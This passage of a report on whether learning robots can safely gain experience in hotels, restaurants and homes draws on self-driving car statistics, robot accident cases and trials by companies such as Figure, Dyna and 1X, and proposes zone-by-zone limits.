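| What the cars must show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
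| A rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths, and even then it would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Waymo can already show fewer injuries than human drivers because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths and the difference is large.

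As self-driving cars improve, it takes longer to measure how good they are because there are fewer failures to count. The human driving they are compared with also changes. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before release, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever method developers use. They recommended limited pilots, and regulations with scheduled reviews so that the rules can change as evidence arrives. *The Enemy of Good* later argued against long delays because safety is so hard to establish before release. But that difficulty supports caution equally well, since a developer who can't rule out serious harm has good reason to keep the first deployments small.

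### Near misses and simulation

Near misses, in which someone could have been hurt but wasn't, provide evidence much faster than injuries because they are more common. Suppose a robot fleet has 500 near misses for every serious injury. At one injury per million hours, 1,000 robots would have about 28 near misses a week. If a new version doubled the danger, there would be about 56, which is far more than chance would normally produce. Engineers could notice the change within a week, but they would need around three years to detect it reliably if they counted only injuries.

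The calculation works only if the ratio of near misses to injuries stays the same, and an update can change that ratio. The café robot that stopped slowing near hands might pass as many hands as before, but each pass would be more dangerous. A useful record would therefore include speed, distance and what the robot was holding. Developers also can't know the ratio if nobody has been hurt yet. Even so, near misses can justify action on their own, and California acted before a Waymo had hit a construction worker.

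Simulation can recreate dangers that are too rare or too harmful to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some of the best available evidence on fatal crashes. But the reconstructions only include mistakes that people made, so they can miss mistakes that few people would make, such as driving between the cones of a closed lane to avoid another hazard.

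### What carries over to robots that handle objects

Waymo's use of separate stages would also work well for other robots. Any developer can begin with trained supervisors, remove them only after good results, and bring them back when something goes wrong. Other robots also share the problem of inattentive supervisors and the risk that one fault will appear across a whole fleet.

Household robots may not follow the same timetable as self-driving cars. When Patel asked why they would not take as long, Levine replied that in 2009 engineers could build an impressive demonstration of a self-driving car, but their perception software failed in new places. Robots now start with much better software, which could shorten the engineering but won't shorten the time needed to observe rare injuries.

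Driving is also a single task, while a household robot might do 50. *It Can Think* describes driving as one of the few jobs valuable enough to justify collecting data almost without end. Every mile adds evidence about much the same skills, but an hour of folding laundry provides almost no evidence about how safely a robot handles hot oil. If a fleet divided its 3 million injury-free hours equally among 50 chores, it would have 60,000 hours for each, and the highest plausible injury rate for any one chore would be 50 per million hours. With weekly updates, each version would have only 1,120 hours per chore, and the highest plausible rate would be about 2,700 per million hours.

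Contact also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A car should almost never touch anything, so engineers can treat any close approach to a person as a warning. A robot that passes someone a cup has to come close to their hand, and a good handover may look much like a near miss. Simulators are also better at predicting where cars will go than how a wet glass will slide through a gripper. A robot's mistakes may be easier to correct than a car's, as Levine argues about washing dishes, which makes the robot easier to train but no easier to prove safe.

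Self-driving cars also have a public crash record. California has required companies that test them to report crashes since 2014, and federal regulators have required this nationwide since 2021. Police reports and traffic surveys provide a crash rate for human drivers as a comparison. Robots that handle objects have no common record of injuries, near misses and hours worked. If a company reported a year without serious injuries, a buyer could not tell whether its robots had worked for a thousand hours or ten million.

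California licenses driverless services and can limit where they operate. Within a week of the November incidents, the state withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways but let its street service continue. Most other robots reach customers through ordinary sales, and usually no permit specifies which rooms or tasks a robot may move on to next. Unless a customer insists on such limits in a contract, the developer alone decides when its robot is ready for a new task, such as using a stove.

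## How safe is it for robots to learn in hotels and restaurants?

Owners and developers should decide separately for each part of a hotel or restaurant whether a robot may work there. A robot that carries soup across the dining room can scald a child, while one that folds towels in the basement can do little harm beyond creasing them.

### Few of the robots that customers meet are learning

Most robots that guests and diners see either navigate a building or repeat programmed movements. In *Real-World Robotics*, Steve Cousins (2025) describes founding Relay Robotics, originally called Savioke, to make delivery robots for hotels. Its engineers had to keep improving the navigation software because real buildings exposed faults that laboratory work had missed, such as trouble with shiny floors. The company learned from deployment, but in Cousins's account people fixed the software by hand rather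 than training a policy on the robots' mistakes.

Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, supplies pairs of stationary robot arms that use a learned policy to fold linen and napkins. The arms run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses, according to heise online. Dyna's chief executive, Lindon Gao, told The Robot Report that the company's models improve with each customer deployment.

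This difference matters when judging accidents. If a robot that only navigates hurts someone, the accident is evidence of how dangerous the place and the load are, but not of how dangerous learned policies are. Similarly, years of uneventful deliveries don't show that a robot with two arms and a learned policy would be safe in the same corridor.

### Hotels, from the laundry to the bedroom

| Zone | Who is there | Worst plausible harm | Who can step in | What a robot can learn |
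|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry room | Trained staff | An arm traps a hand, or someone touches a hot ironing roller | A laundry worker in the room | Folding varied fabric to a customer's standard |
| Corridors and lifts | Guests, including children and people who have been drinking | A frail guest falls, or the robot blocks an escape route in a fire | Often nobody nearby | Getting past people, luggage and glare |
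| Vacant guest rooms | A room attendant, at times | A contaminated glass makes the next guest ill | The attendant | Making beds, cleaning, and handling whatever guests leave behind |
| Occupied guest rooms | Guests who may be asleep or undressed | An injury to a sleeping guest or a child, or a leak of intimate video | Only the guest | How to work around people in a bedroom, at the cost of recording them |

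The laundry room is the best of these places for a robot to learn. In a 2025 demonstration of Dyna's first model, DYNA-1, a robot folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours without help. Robotics & Automation News (2025) gives its success rate as over 99.4% and its speed as 60% of a person's. That means about four failures, and after each one someone probably just had to refold a napkin.

A robot can complete almost every task and still leave staff with a lot to do. In a press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) states that DYNA-1 and its successor, DYNA-2, both complete 99.9% of tasks. But at a customer's site new to both models, only 46% of DYNA-1's work and 87% of DYNA-2's met the customer's standard. If those rates applied to 700 napkins, staff would have to inspect all 700 and refold 378 from the older model or 91 from the newer one. These failures are close to ideal for learning because they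 hurt nobody, and each rejected napkin can serve as an example if someone records the rejection.

Laundry work can also take a robot into riskier places. In November 2026 the Chinese company ACE Robotics presented a system that does a full hotel laundry cycle, starting with collecting the baskets, as Al Bayan reported in *روبوت ينجز مهمة الغسيل في الفنادق بـ 18 ثانية* (2026). If a robot fetches the baskets from the guest floors, it will meet guests. A hotel should therefore assess folding, loading the machines and fetching baskets separately.

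Relay's hotel robot, which carries small items from the front desk to guests' doors, could get off the lift at the wrong floor. It could lose its network connection when the lift doors closed, so the message that it had reached the third floor might arrive only as the doors were closing again. The robot would then ride on to the fifth floor, drive to room 505 and telephone room 305. Engineers solved this by fitting a barometer, because air pressure falls measurably from one storey to the next.

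A delivery to the wrong floor is harmless, but a lost connection could stop a remote operator from helping when a robot needs it. Brooks points out that hotels once had to install Wi-Fi before they could use robots, and that guests now expect it everywhere. A metal lift can still block the signal, so a robot has to be safe inside one without remote help.

Relay's robots stop where they cannot see. In one hospital, the afternoon sun blinded a robot's sensors at the same spot each day, and the robot stayed stuck until engineers wrote software that Cousins calls "virtual sunglasses." Stopping is a reasonable way to stay safe in a corridor if the robot leaves room for people to get past, especially during a fire.

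The risk changes when a delivery robot gets an arm. Relay built a version that pressed the lift buttons itself, and it worked in 12 hotels. People liked it less than the original, which stood quietly facing the door, because it moved around while they were trying to reach the same buttons. A lift is a poor place for a robot to learn to use an arm, because people inside have little room to step back.

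Vacant rooms offer much more to learn. A hotel may have hundreds of rooms with the same furniture, and guests leave each one in a different state. But according to *This South Korean hotel worker is training a robot* (Kim, 2026), current humanoids would need several hours to clean a room that a person cleans in about 40 minutes. If a hotel has four hours between one guest's departure and the next one's arrival, such a robot might not finish a single room. It would do better to practise in rooms that the hotel isn't selling that night.

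RLWRLD, a South Korean start-up, uses a suite on the 34th floor of Lotte Hotel Seoul as a laboratory. About ten of the hotel's food and drinks staff wear cameras on their heads, chests and hands while they fold napkins and wipe glasses. Engineers then repeat the tasks in motion-tracking gloves and use the recordings to train test robots, often with a person guiding the machine. In one demonstration a guided robot knocked over a dish at the minibar, but this didn't matter because the suite was closed. Lotte hopes to have robots cleaning rooms and doing other work behind the scenes by 2029.

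*Robots humanoïdes au Novotel Singapore on Stevens* (La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie, 2026) reports that the company YYForce plans to record room attendants at a Novotel in Singapore for the same purpose. Both projects begin with recordings of people at work and keep untrained robots away from guests.

Even an empty room contains hazards that a camera can miss, such as a drinking glass that the robot has wiped with the toilet cloth. Rooms that guests are still using are harder because they contain medicine, passports and open laptops. A hotel should start with rooms whose guests have checked out and give the robot separate, colour-coded tools for the bathroom.

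### Why a learning robot should stay out of occupied rooms

Japan's Henn na Hotel, which opened in Nagasaki Prefecture in 2015, put a small robot assistant in each room. The assistant mistook snoring for voice commands and woke guests, according to The Independent's article *Japan robot hotel fires most of its 'annoying' robotic staff*. The assistant also couldn't answer simple questions, such as when the nearby theme park opened.

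In 2019 the hotel withdrew more than half of its 243 robots. They included the room assistants, two velociraptors at the check-in desk and two luggage carriers, according to Hotel Management Network. Nothing in the accounts of the hotel suggests that the complaints were used as training data, so guests put up with the failures without improving later guests' stays.

A second Henn na Hotel, near Tokyo, had a more serious problem. In October 2019 the security engineer Lance Vick disclosed that someone could tamper with the Tapia robots facing the beds and then watch and listen to later guests over the internet. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Bedside Robots May Have Been Used to Spy on Hotel Guests* that the weakness affected 100 robots. Vick posted that the manufacturer had had 90 days to respond. According to The Tokyo Reporter, the hotel's owner, H.I.S., apologised, carried out maintenance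 on the robots and said it had no evidence that anyone had gained such access.

Using Tapia, a bedside assistant, to spy on guests would have been an abuse of it, but a learning robot would store video of the room as part of its normal operation, and people might watch that video. Guests could agree to this at check-in, but their agreement would not cover a partner, a child or a visitor who arrives later. Learning in occupied rooms would also add very little, because the hotel has empty rooms with the same beds and bathrooms. Relay's robots hand over their deliveries at the door, and a learning robot could stop there too.

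Some hotels may make such limits easier to enforce by giving each job to a different robot. *World's First Robot-Run Hotel Set to Open in China by 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Pudu Robotics' plan to supply a hotel in Shenzhen with robots for check-in, luggage, cleaning, room service and security. If the luggage robot has no reason to enter a bedroom, the hotel can block it from doing so.

### Restaurants, from the dining floor to the fryer

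| Zone | Who is there | Worst plausible harm | Who can step in | What a robot can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining floor | Customers, some of them children, drunk or distracted, and busy waiters | A serious scald | A waiter who is close by and has a free hand | Routes through a moving crowd |
| Dishwashing | Kitchen staff | A deep cut, or a splinter of glass on a clean plate | Someone at the next sink | Gripping wet, greasy and transparent objects |
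| Food preparation | Cooks | A fatal allergic reaction, or a knife wound | A cook, who can see the knife but not a trace of peanut | Handling soft and irregular food |
| Hot line | Cooks working fast in a narrow space | Severe burns or a fire | A cook, who may have to reach past hot oil | Little that a programmed arm could not do |

On 14 November 2026, a young boy at a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea, looked behind him as he walked and collided with a serving robot. Hot beef-rib soup spilled onto his arm and caused second-degree burns, and doctors advised a year of check-ups. According to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026), his guardian denied that he had been running or playing. The guardian argued that the restaurant should have covered the soup or placed it lower on the robot. Press coverage gives no details of how the robot was controlled, and there is no sign that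 it was learning.

A robot that sees a child in time still has a problem, because hard braking can spill the soup. Under steady braking, the surface of the liquid tilts until its slope equals the deceleration divided by gravity. If the braking starts suddenly, the soup can slosh about twice as high:

rise at the rim ≈ 2 × bowl radius × deceleration ÷ 9.81

The table applies this to a bowl 18 centimetres across. It leaves out the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake.

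| Space between soup and rim | Hardest braking without a spill | Stopping distance at 1 m/s | Stopping distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.55 m/s² | 92 cm | 23 cm |
| 2 cm | 1.1 m/s² | 46 cm | 11 cm |
| 4 cm | 2.2 m/s² | 23 cm | 6 cm |

A robot moving at 1 metre per second with a nearly full bowl therefore needs almost a metre to stop without spilling. If a child steps out half a metre ahead, the robot must either spill the soup or hit the child. LG Electronics' *‘LG 클로이 서브봇’, 더 똑똑해졌다* (2023) describes a serving robot with independent suspension on its six wheels, partly to reduce spills from sudden stops. Suspension smooths out bumps and jerks, but the robot must still brake hard to stop in a short distance.

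Better training would not remove this conflict, and a reward that penalised time could make it worse. A tight lid on the soup would help much more, and would also protect a child who walks into a robot that has already stopped. If the robot carried the soup lower, a spill would land on someone's feet rather than their face, but a toddler could reach the bowl. A restaurant without suitable lids could have waiters carry the soup and let the robot carry the salads.

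Restaurants can't rely on parents to prevent collisions. In March 2024, a serving robot at a restaurant in Chaozhou, China, knocked down a child under four who was running around, and the child's brow was cut. The restaurant argued that its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch the child, but a court held it responsible for half the loss because it couldn't prove it had taken adequate care (People's Daily, *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, 2026). The judge advised restaurants to put up clear signs, plan the robots' routes better, maintain the machines and train staff.

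Programmed robots can be disruptive too. In early 2026, a humanoid dancing for customers at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked plates and chopsticks off a table, and staff had to restrain it (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*). An employee blamed a colleague for accidentally starting a more vigorous dance.

eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* reports that Haidilao gave NBC News a different explanation, saying that the movements were preprogrammed, the robot had not malfunctioned, and staff had moved it closer to the table at a guest's request. Both explanations may be true. TechSpot reported no injuries, but hot pot restaurants keep boiling broth on the table, so the robot could easily have hurt someone. The dance was safe in an open space and became dangerous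 when the robot was moved a metre or two. If the robot had been able to measure the space around it, it could have been programmed not to start the dance there.

These cases don't show how often such accidents happen. Restaurant robots are widely used in South Korea, where 80.4% of 1,000 consumers surveyed had used one, as 정 (2026) reports in *식당마다 '척척' 음식 나르는 로봇…손님 1000명에게 물었더니 '반전'*. The industry expected the country to have about 11,000 serving robots by the end of 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Era of 10,000 Domestic Serving Robots Opens This Year*. If each worked ten hours a day, together they would work about 3 million hours in 27 days. If restaurants had to report injuries and robot operating hours, that would be enough data to test whether serious injuries happen less than once per million hours.

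Research does not fill the gap. *Why Do Service Robots Fail?* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reasons for failure in practice, starting with 863 studies and selecting only 34. It found that most research had concentrated on the robots' benefits.

### In the kitchen, the harm can leave with the food

Dishwashing is probably the best restaurant job for a robot learning to use its hands. The public isn't there, a broken plate is cheap, and the robot can practice on wet glasses, which are hard for robots to handle. The dishwashing machine also does the cleaning that matters most for hygiene, as long as the robot loads it properly. Staff should take out the knives first, and throw away everything in a rack where a glass has broken, because a splinter could end up in someone's food.

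A mistake in food preparation can kill someone who never goes near the robot, even though the work looks calmer than a dining room. Suppose a robot chops peanuts and then slices cucumber for a salad with the same blade. A customer with a severe peanut allergy eats the salad and stops breathing. The robot's record would show a success and nobody would see anything to correct, as with bread sliced on a board that has held raw chicken.

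Hygiene rules already deal with part of this. The US Food and Drug Administration's Food Code, which many states have adopted, requires kitchens to clean equipment when they switch from raw to ready-to-eat food and, in most cases, at least every four hours while it is in use with food that spoils easily. A robot's fingers count as equipment, and they may have joints and soft pads that can trap food. Gloves or removable fingers would make cleaning easier.

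Kitchens should not rely on a robot's learned policy to keep allergens separate. A kitchen can supply the robot's ingredients in labelled containers, use fixed software to check the labels against each order, and have a person prepare any meal for a customer with an allergy. The robot can then learn skills such as how hard to grip a tomato, without having to learn about allergies from mistakes that could kill a customer.

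Knives are a more familiar danger. Dyna reports that DYNA-2 can recover without human help when something disturbs it during tasks such as chopping food, whereas Dyna's older type of model needed a person to step in. This makes the robot more reliable, but in a busy kitchen the disturbance may be a cook's arm, and a robot that keeps cutting after someone bumps into it could be more dangerous than one that gives up. A robot holding a blade should respond to unexpected contact by stopping, putting the blade down and waiting for a person to restart it.

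A test kitchen is a better place to find such problems. Seoul Shinmun reported in *경북 포항시, 외식산업 일꾼으로 로봇 키운다* (2026) that the South Korean city of Pohang has set up a centre for restaurant robots with a test bed, a data platform and support for testing. Staff at such a centre can swab a robot's gripper after each task and send the sample to a laboratory. The developer can then label each task with the laboratory result, which a camera could not provide.

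The hot line, where cooks fry and grill, is the worst place in the building for a robot to experiment. Frying oil is usually about 180°C, the floor may be greasy, and cooks pass close behind one another. Stopping suddenly can also be dangerous, because if an arm freezes with its basket in the oil, the food keeps cooking and may eventually catch fire. A safer response is to hang the basket above the fryer and turn off the heat, using a control that works even if the arm has failed.

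The robot also has little to learn there. Lifting a basket after three minutes is the same movement every time, so a programmed arm behind a guard can do it with a timer. The robots that learned to brew tea and mix cocktails did so in tests without customers. A developer who wants a robot to learn to pour can start the same way, with cold water.

### Staff as robot minders

A restaurant robot depends on the people around it. At EMei, a restaurant in Philadelphia, a serving robot brought the food to the table, and a waiter lifted the dishes off and presented them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). This is sensible because customers don't have to reach for hot dishes. The owner thought the robot might help each server with 20% of their workload.

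Looking after the robot can use up that time. If it got stuck six times an hour and a waiter needed two minutes to free it each time, the waiter would gain nothing. After the Henn na hotel withdrew its robots, one employee said work was easier without frequent calls from guests about the machines, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Humans 1, Robots 0*.

A robot that learns on the job adds more work for staff. A waiter who corrects the robot and labels its attempts produces training data for the developer, usually while serving a full set of tables. The employer should count this as part of the job, with time and pay to match, and the developer could reasonably bear some of the cost. Giving waiters time for this would also improve the data, because a waiter in a hurry is likely to label an attempt a success just to get the robot moving again.

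Staff may also get hurt. At Haidilao, they grabbed a moving humanoid, which put their hands close to its joints. A stop button that every employee had practised using would have been safer. *음식업 서비스 로봇 도입이 직무와 작업장 안전에 미치는 영향* (Korea Labor Institute, 2026) found that service robots affect workplace safety in restaurants and change how staff and customers deal with each other.

Under the European Union's 1989 directive on safety at work, employers must assess the risks to their staff and train them when new equipment arrives. Workers have duties too, but these do not reduce the employer's responsibility. A restaurant therefore can't rely on a waiter as its main safeguard and then blame the waiter for looking away. If its safety plan depends on someone watching the robot, that person needs to be free to do so.

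The Lotte employees wear cameras so that robots can learn their skills, and some may worry that the robots will later replace them. Hotels should let staff decline to be recorded without penalty, and keep cameras out of changing rooms and break areas.

### When do staff and repetition make learning safer?

Developers often argue that businesses are safer places for robots to learn than homes, because staff are present and the same tasks repeat. Both reasons apply to folding linen away from guests. The worker at the next table knows the machine, can reach the stop button and has no customers to serve. The robot's arm is fixed in place, and the towels and napkins it handles can't hurt anyone.

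Repetition also produces safety evidence quickly. A hotel robot that folds towels for 16 hours a day, all year, accumulates 5,840 hours of experience. About 514 such robots would reach 3 million hours in a year, and nearly all of that time would be relevant to folding the next towel. A household robot that spends half an hour a day on laundry would need 32 days to match one day of the hotel robot's experience. As in other repetitive jobs, though, the hotel robot would eventually have little left to learn.

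The argument fails for hot food in a crowd. The people between the kitchen and table 12 change every night, even if the robot's route doesn't. The robot most needs help when the dining room is full, because more children, bags and chairs are in its way, but that is also when the waiters are busiest. Soup falls from a tray to a child's arm in less than half a second. A waiter might take two seconds to reach the robot on a quiet afternoon, and longer on a Saturday evening, when they may be carrying four plates with their back turned.

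Restaurants can still let robots learn about crowds without having them carry hot soup near customers. Before opening time, a robot can practise its routes and braking with bowls of cold water. During service, it can carry menus, clean napkins or bread, slowly enough that a collision would not knock anyone over. It will meet the same distracted adults and running children as it would when carrying soup, and its near misses will show how often someone would have been burned.

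## How safe is it for robots to learn in people's homes?

Whether a robot can safely learn in a home depends largely on who lives there and what they let it touch. A hot pan, a box of pills and a two-year-old may all be in the same room. In a restaurant, a manager can have the robot carry napkins and the waiters carry the soup, but most homes have no one whose job is to set such limits.

### What robots can do in a home today

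The most useful recent evidence comes from Figure's September 2026 trials. According to Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent robots in without any new training. Figure had trained the robots on the same three chores in other places, with a separate version of the policy for each chore, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them. 박 (2026) reports the counts from Figure's own chart in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

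| Chore | What counted as success | Without Figure's human-behaviour data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

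Figure reports the lower total as 9%, although the counts come to 8%. Either way, most of the improvement came from recordings of people, which Figure calls Index. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recording every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. That is five times what Physical Intelligence's robots collected in a year for the company's first model.

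The robot may have been good at picking up individual toys despite its low score, because it had to clear all 14. With a 94% chance of picking up each toy, it would clear them all only about 40% of the time. To do so nine times out of ten, it would need to succeed with more than 99% of toys. Rivière and Denain estimated that a robot costing about $20,000 would find a large market once it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability, so Figure still needs to make its robot more reliable.

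极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some of Figure's competitors think its model doesn't generalise at all. The counts make that hard to accept for these three chores, but they don't show whether the model can generalise to other chores.

The success rates also don't measure harm. If someone had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure, just like a trial where the robot left a folded towel beside the basket, so the rates don't show how many of the 183 failures were dangerous. A robot could also tread on the cat's tail while putting every toy away and still score a success.

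Robots are less capable at other household chores. In February, Rivière and Denain found that folding laundry and tidying were closest to being ready for homes, though robots took two to ten times as long as a person. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans. No robot had loaded a dishwasher, put things away and wiped the surfaces as one job, and no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

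Parts of that survey are already out of date. It found no sign that Figure's robot could tidy an unfamiliar room, but the robot has since done so in the September trials. Newer models have also operated kitchen appliances in rooms that were new to them. The survey's warning about cooking still holds, because a robot can't undo burning food, and the worst mistakes can start a fire.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) gives a much lower success rate of 12%, taken from Stanford's AI Index in April. This doesn't contradict Figure's result, since Figure picked three chores and trained for them. Progress has still surprised experts. The roboticist who designed the household challenges for humanoids had thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American.

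### NEO and the people who operate it

The humanoid closest to reaching ordinary buyers is NEO, made by 1X. Salvador gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with a refundable deposit of $200. 1X promised its first American deliveries for 2026 and plans to reach other countries from 2027. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November. Some employees were using a rejected NEO head at home to control the television, but by early December there were no reports of a customer receiving a whole robot.

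NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, stands 1.68 metres tall and has a soft polymer lattice under a washable cover. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) lists the manufacturer's other figures, including a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and the ability to lift 70 kilograms. A rigid robot of that weight would have to slow to about 0.4 metres per second to stay within the contact limit for an adult's chest. NEO's padding should make a bump less painful, but 1X would need crash tests to show how much faster it lets the robot move within that limit. The padding would help less in a fall, which releases about eight times as much energy as the robot carries at walking pace.

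The manufacturer also lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second. At that speed, NEO would have almost 20 times as much kinetic energy as when it walks. It doesn't need to run that fast in a home, so a controller that can't be changed by updates should prevent it from doing so.

1X has set some sensible limits on what NEO handles. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that it won't pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This prevents many of the worst kitchen accidents, such as bringing a toddler a knife, as one robot did in simulation, but it doesn't protect a toddler standing behind NEO when it steps back. Home robots also need rules for how they act around people, such as sitting down when a small child enters the room.

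In July, 1X introduced new hands that can sense touch and control their force. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) points out that the hands will be of limited use until the robot can do chores reliably by itself. It often can't yet, and owners can schedule sessions in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich admitted operators would do most of the work at first. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in 2025, an operator controlled it throughout and took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

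A remote operator can use human judgement in an unfamiliar home, for example to recognise that what looks like a toy on the rug is a hamster. This probably makes the early months safer. But because of video delay, an operator can't be relied on to stop an arm before it reaches a child, so the robot still needs its own way to do that. A contributor to The Robot Report argued that 1X should sell NEO as a way for people to do housework remotely. That would be more honest about who does the chores, but it would also mean a stranger looking around the house for hours at a time.

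### Collecting household data in other ways

1X's competitors are after the same variety of homes, but several of them collect it without putting a walking robot among families.

| Company | Where its household data comes from | What could go wrong during collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1X | NEO working in customers' homes, alone or with an operator | Injury, damage and loss of privacy |
| Figure | Recordings of people, and robot trials in rented homes | Mainly loss of privacy |
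| Sunday | People doing their own chores in sensor gloves | Mainly loss of privacy |
| Weave | A stationary robot that folds customers' laundry | A pinched hand, and loss of privacy |

Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, a property company that owns more than 100,000 homes. Figure records people in these homes and says its model learned to navigate a cluttered room using only video of people. Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* argues that the main benefit is the variety of the footage rather than the amount, because home robots fail on unfamiliar layouts and clutter. Sunday's gloves have the same shape as its robot's hands, so the robot can copy the grasps they record.

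Neither kind of recording shows how a robot fails, but Weave's approach does. Its robot folds clothes in one place, and when it gets stuck, a remote worker corrects it for a few seconds. Because the robot stays put, it can't fall down the stairs or enter the bathroom. But it also sees only laundry, so it doesn't learn about other things in a home, such as dogs.

### Why homes are hard

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics and gives home cleaning as an example, because every home has different objects in different places. A robot that has practised in a hundred kitchens may still encounter a stove with its controls on the side, where a child can reach them. The NESS's *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) describes homes as chaotic, full of breakable things, and arranged for people.

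The people and pets in a home are a larger safety problem than the furniture. A toddler may hang from the robot's arm or crawl under the robot, and won't move away when it beeps. A dog may attack the robot or sleep across the top step of the stairs. An older person may grab the robot for support, and a light robot could then fall with them. No trained worker is there to watch for danger, and a parent who could press the stop button may be in another room.

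Homes also contain everyday hazards. A stumble on the stairs can break a hip, and a robot that wipes the stove may knock a knob and leave the gas on. Medicines are harder to handle safely than they look. Figure has shown its robot taking a single pill from a medication box and dispensing five millilitres from a syringe, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. That is impressive dexterity, but the robot's camera may not be able to tell two white tablets apart, so it could pick up the wrong one.

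Much of a household robot's value comes from working unobserved. Rivière and Denain note that owners won't mind a slow robot if they can leave it to get on with the job. A robot is least likely to hurt someone in a collision when the house is empty, but nobody is there to notice a problem before it gets worse. If the robot cracks a hose behind the washing machine at nine in the morning, the water may run until someone comes home at six. A robot working alone should therefore be barred from using taps, heat and anything else that could flood or burn the house.

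### What counts in favour of homes

Homes also have advantages. A robot in a flat may meet three people in a day, while a serving robot passes hundreds. The owner has chosen to have it and can switch it off. Robots such as NEO are fairly light, and mistakes in chores like folding towels are easy to fix.

The small number of people in a home offers only limited reassurance, because the same few are exposed to the robot every day. If a robot works for three hours a day while the family is at home, each family member spends 1,095 hours a year around it. Someone who eats for an hour each week at a restaurant with a serving robot spends 52 hours a year around that robot.

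The standard of one serious injury per million hours of operation also looks weaker in a home. If each robot worked three hours a day, about one household in 900 would have a serious injury each year. Across 100,000 households, that is roughly 110 serious injuries a year, many of them to people who used the robot only to fold laundry. Developers of robots for ordinary families should therefore set a stricter target, which will take longer to verify. Even to support the one-per-million standard, a thousand robots working three hours a day would need 1,000 days without a serious injury.

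Consent is a stronger argument, at least when everyone in the home is an adult who can refuse. It is strongest when the person taking the risk also has the most to gain. For someone who can't use their arms, a slow robot that fetches a dropped phone may save an hour of waiting for a carer. There is less evidence on personal care. Salvador describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life along with concerns about usability and safety. It covered many kinds of robot, so it doesn't show that the new humanoids can safely help someone wash or get out of bed.

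### What vacuums and lawnmowers have shown

Millions of households already have robots. Rivière and Denain estimated the combined market for robot cleaners and lawnmowers at $10 billion a year and expected it to double within five years. The use of these machines provides the closest thing to a safety record for home robots, although public injury statistics rarely separate them from ordinary vacuums and mowers.

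Robot vacuums appear to hurt people very rarely. In one unusual case in 2015, a South Korean woman was napping on her floor when her robot vacuum sucked up her hair, and paramedics had to free her. More often, the robot spreads a pet's mess across the carpet or trips someone. Injuries are rare mainly for physical reasons. A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, while the humanoid NEO has about 160 times as much at a walk. The vacuum also has no arms, is too low to topple onto anyone, and is safe as soon as it stops. Its record is therefore good evidence about small, low machines but of very little use to someone buying a humanoid.

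Robotic lawnmowers are a better comparison because they have blades. In a study published in 2021, Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs. No mower reacted until it touched a hedgehog, and none detected the smallest young ones. Some models did no damage, while others cut the animals badly. In tests with dummy limbs, the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest also found that robot mowers can injure a child's foot or hand. Manufacturers tell owners to keep children off the lawn, but this works only if an adult is watching.

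Some German cities, including Cologne, have banned robot mowers at night, when hedgehogs are active. Because the ban doesn't depend on the mower recognising a hedgehog, it works for old models as well as new ones. A household could take the same approach by running its robot only while the children are at school.

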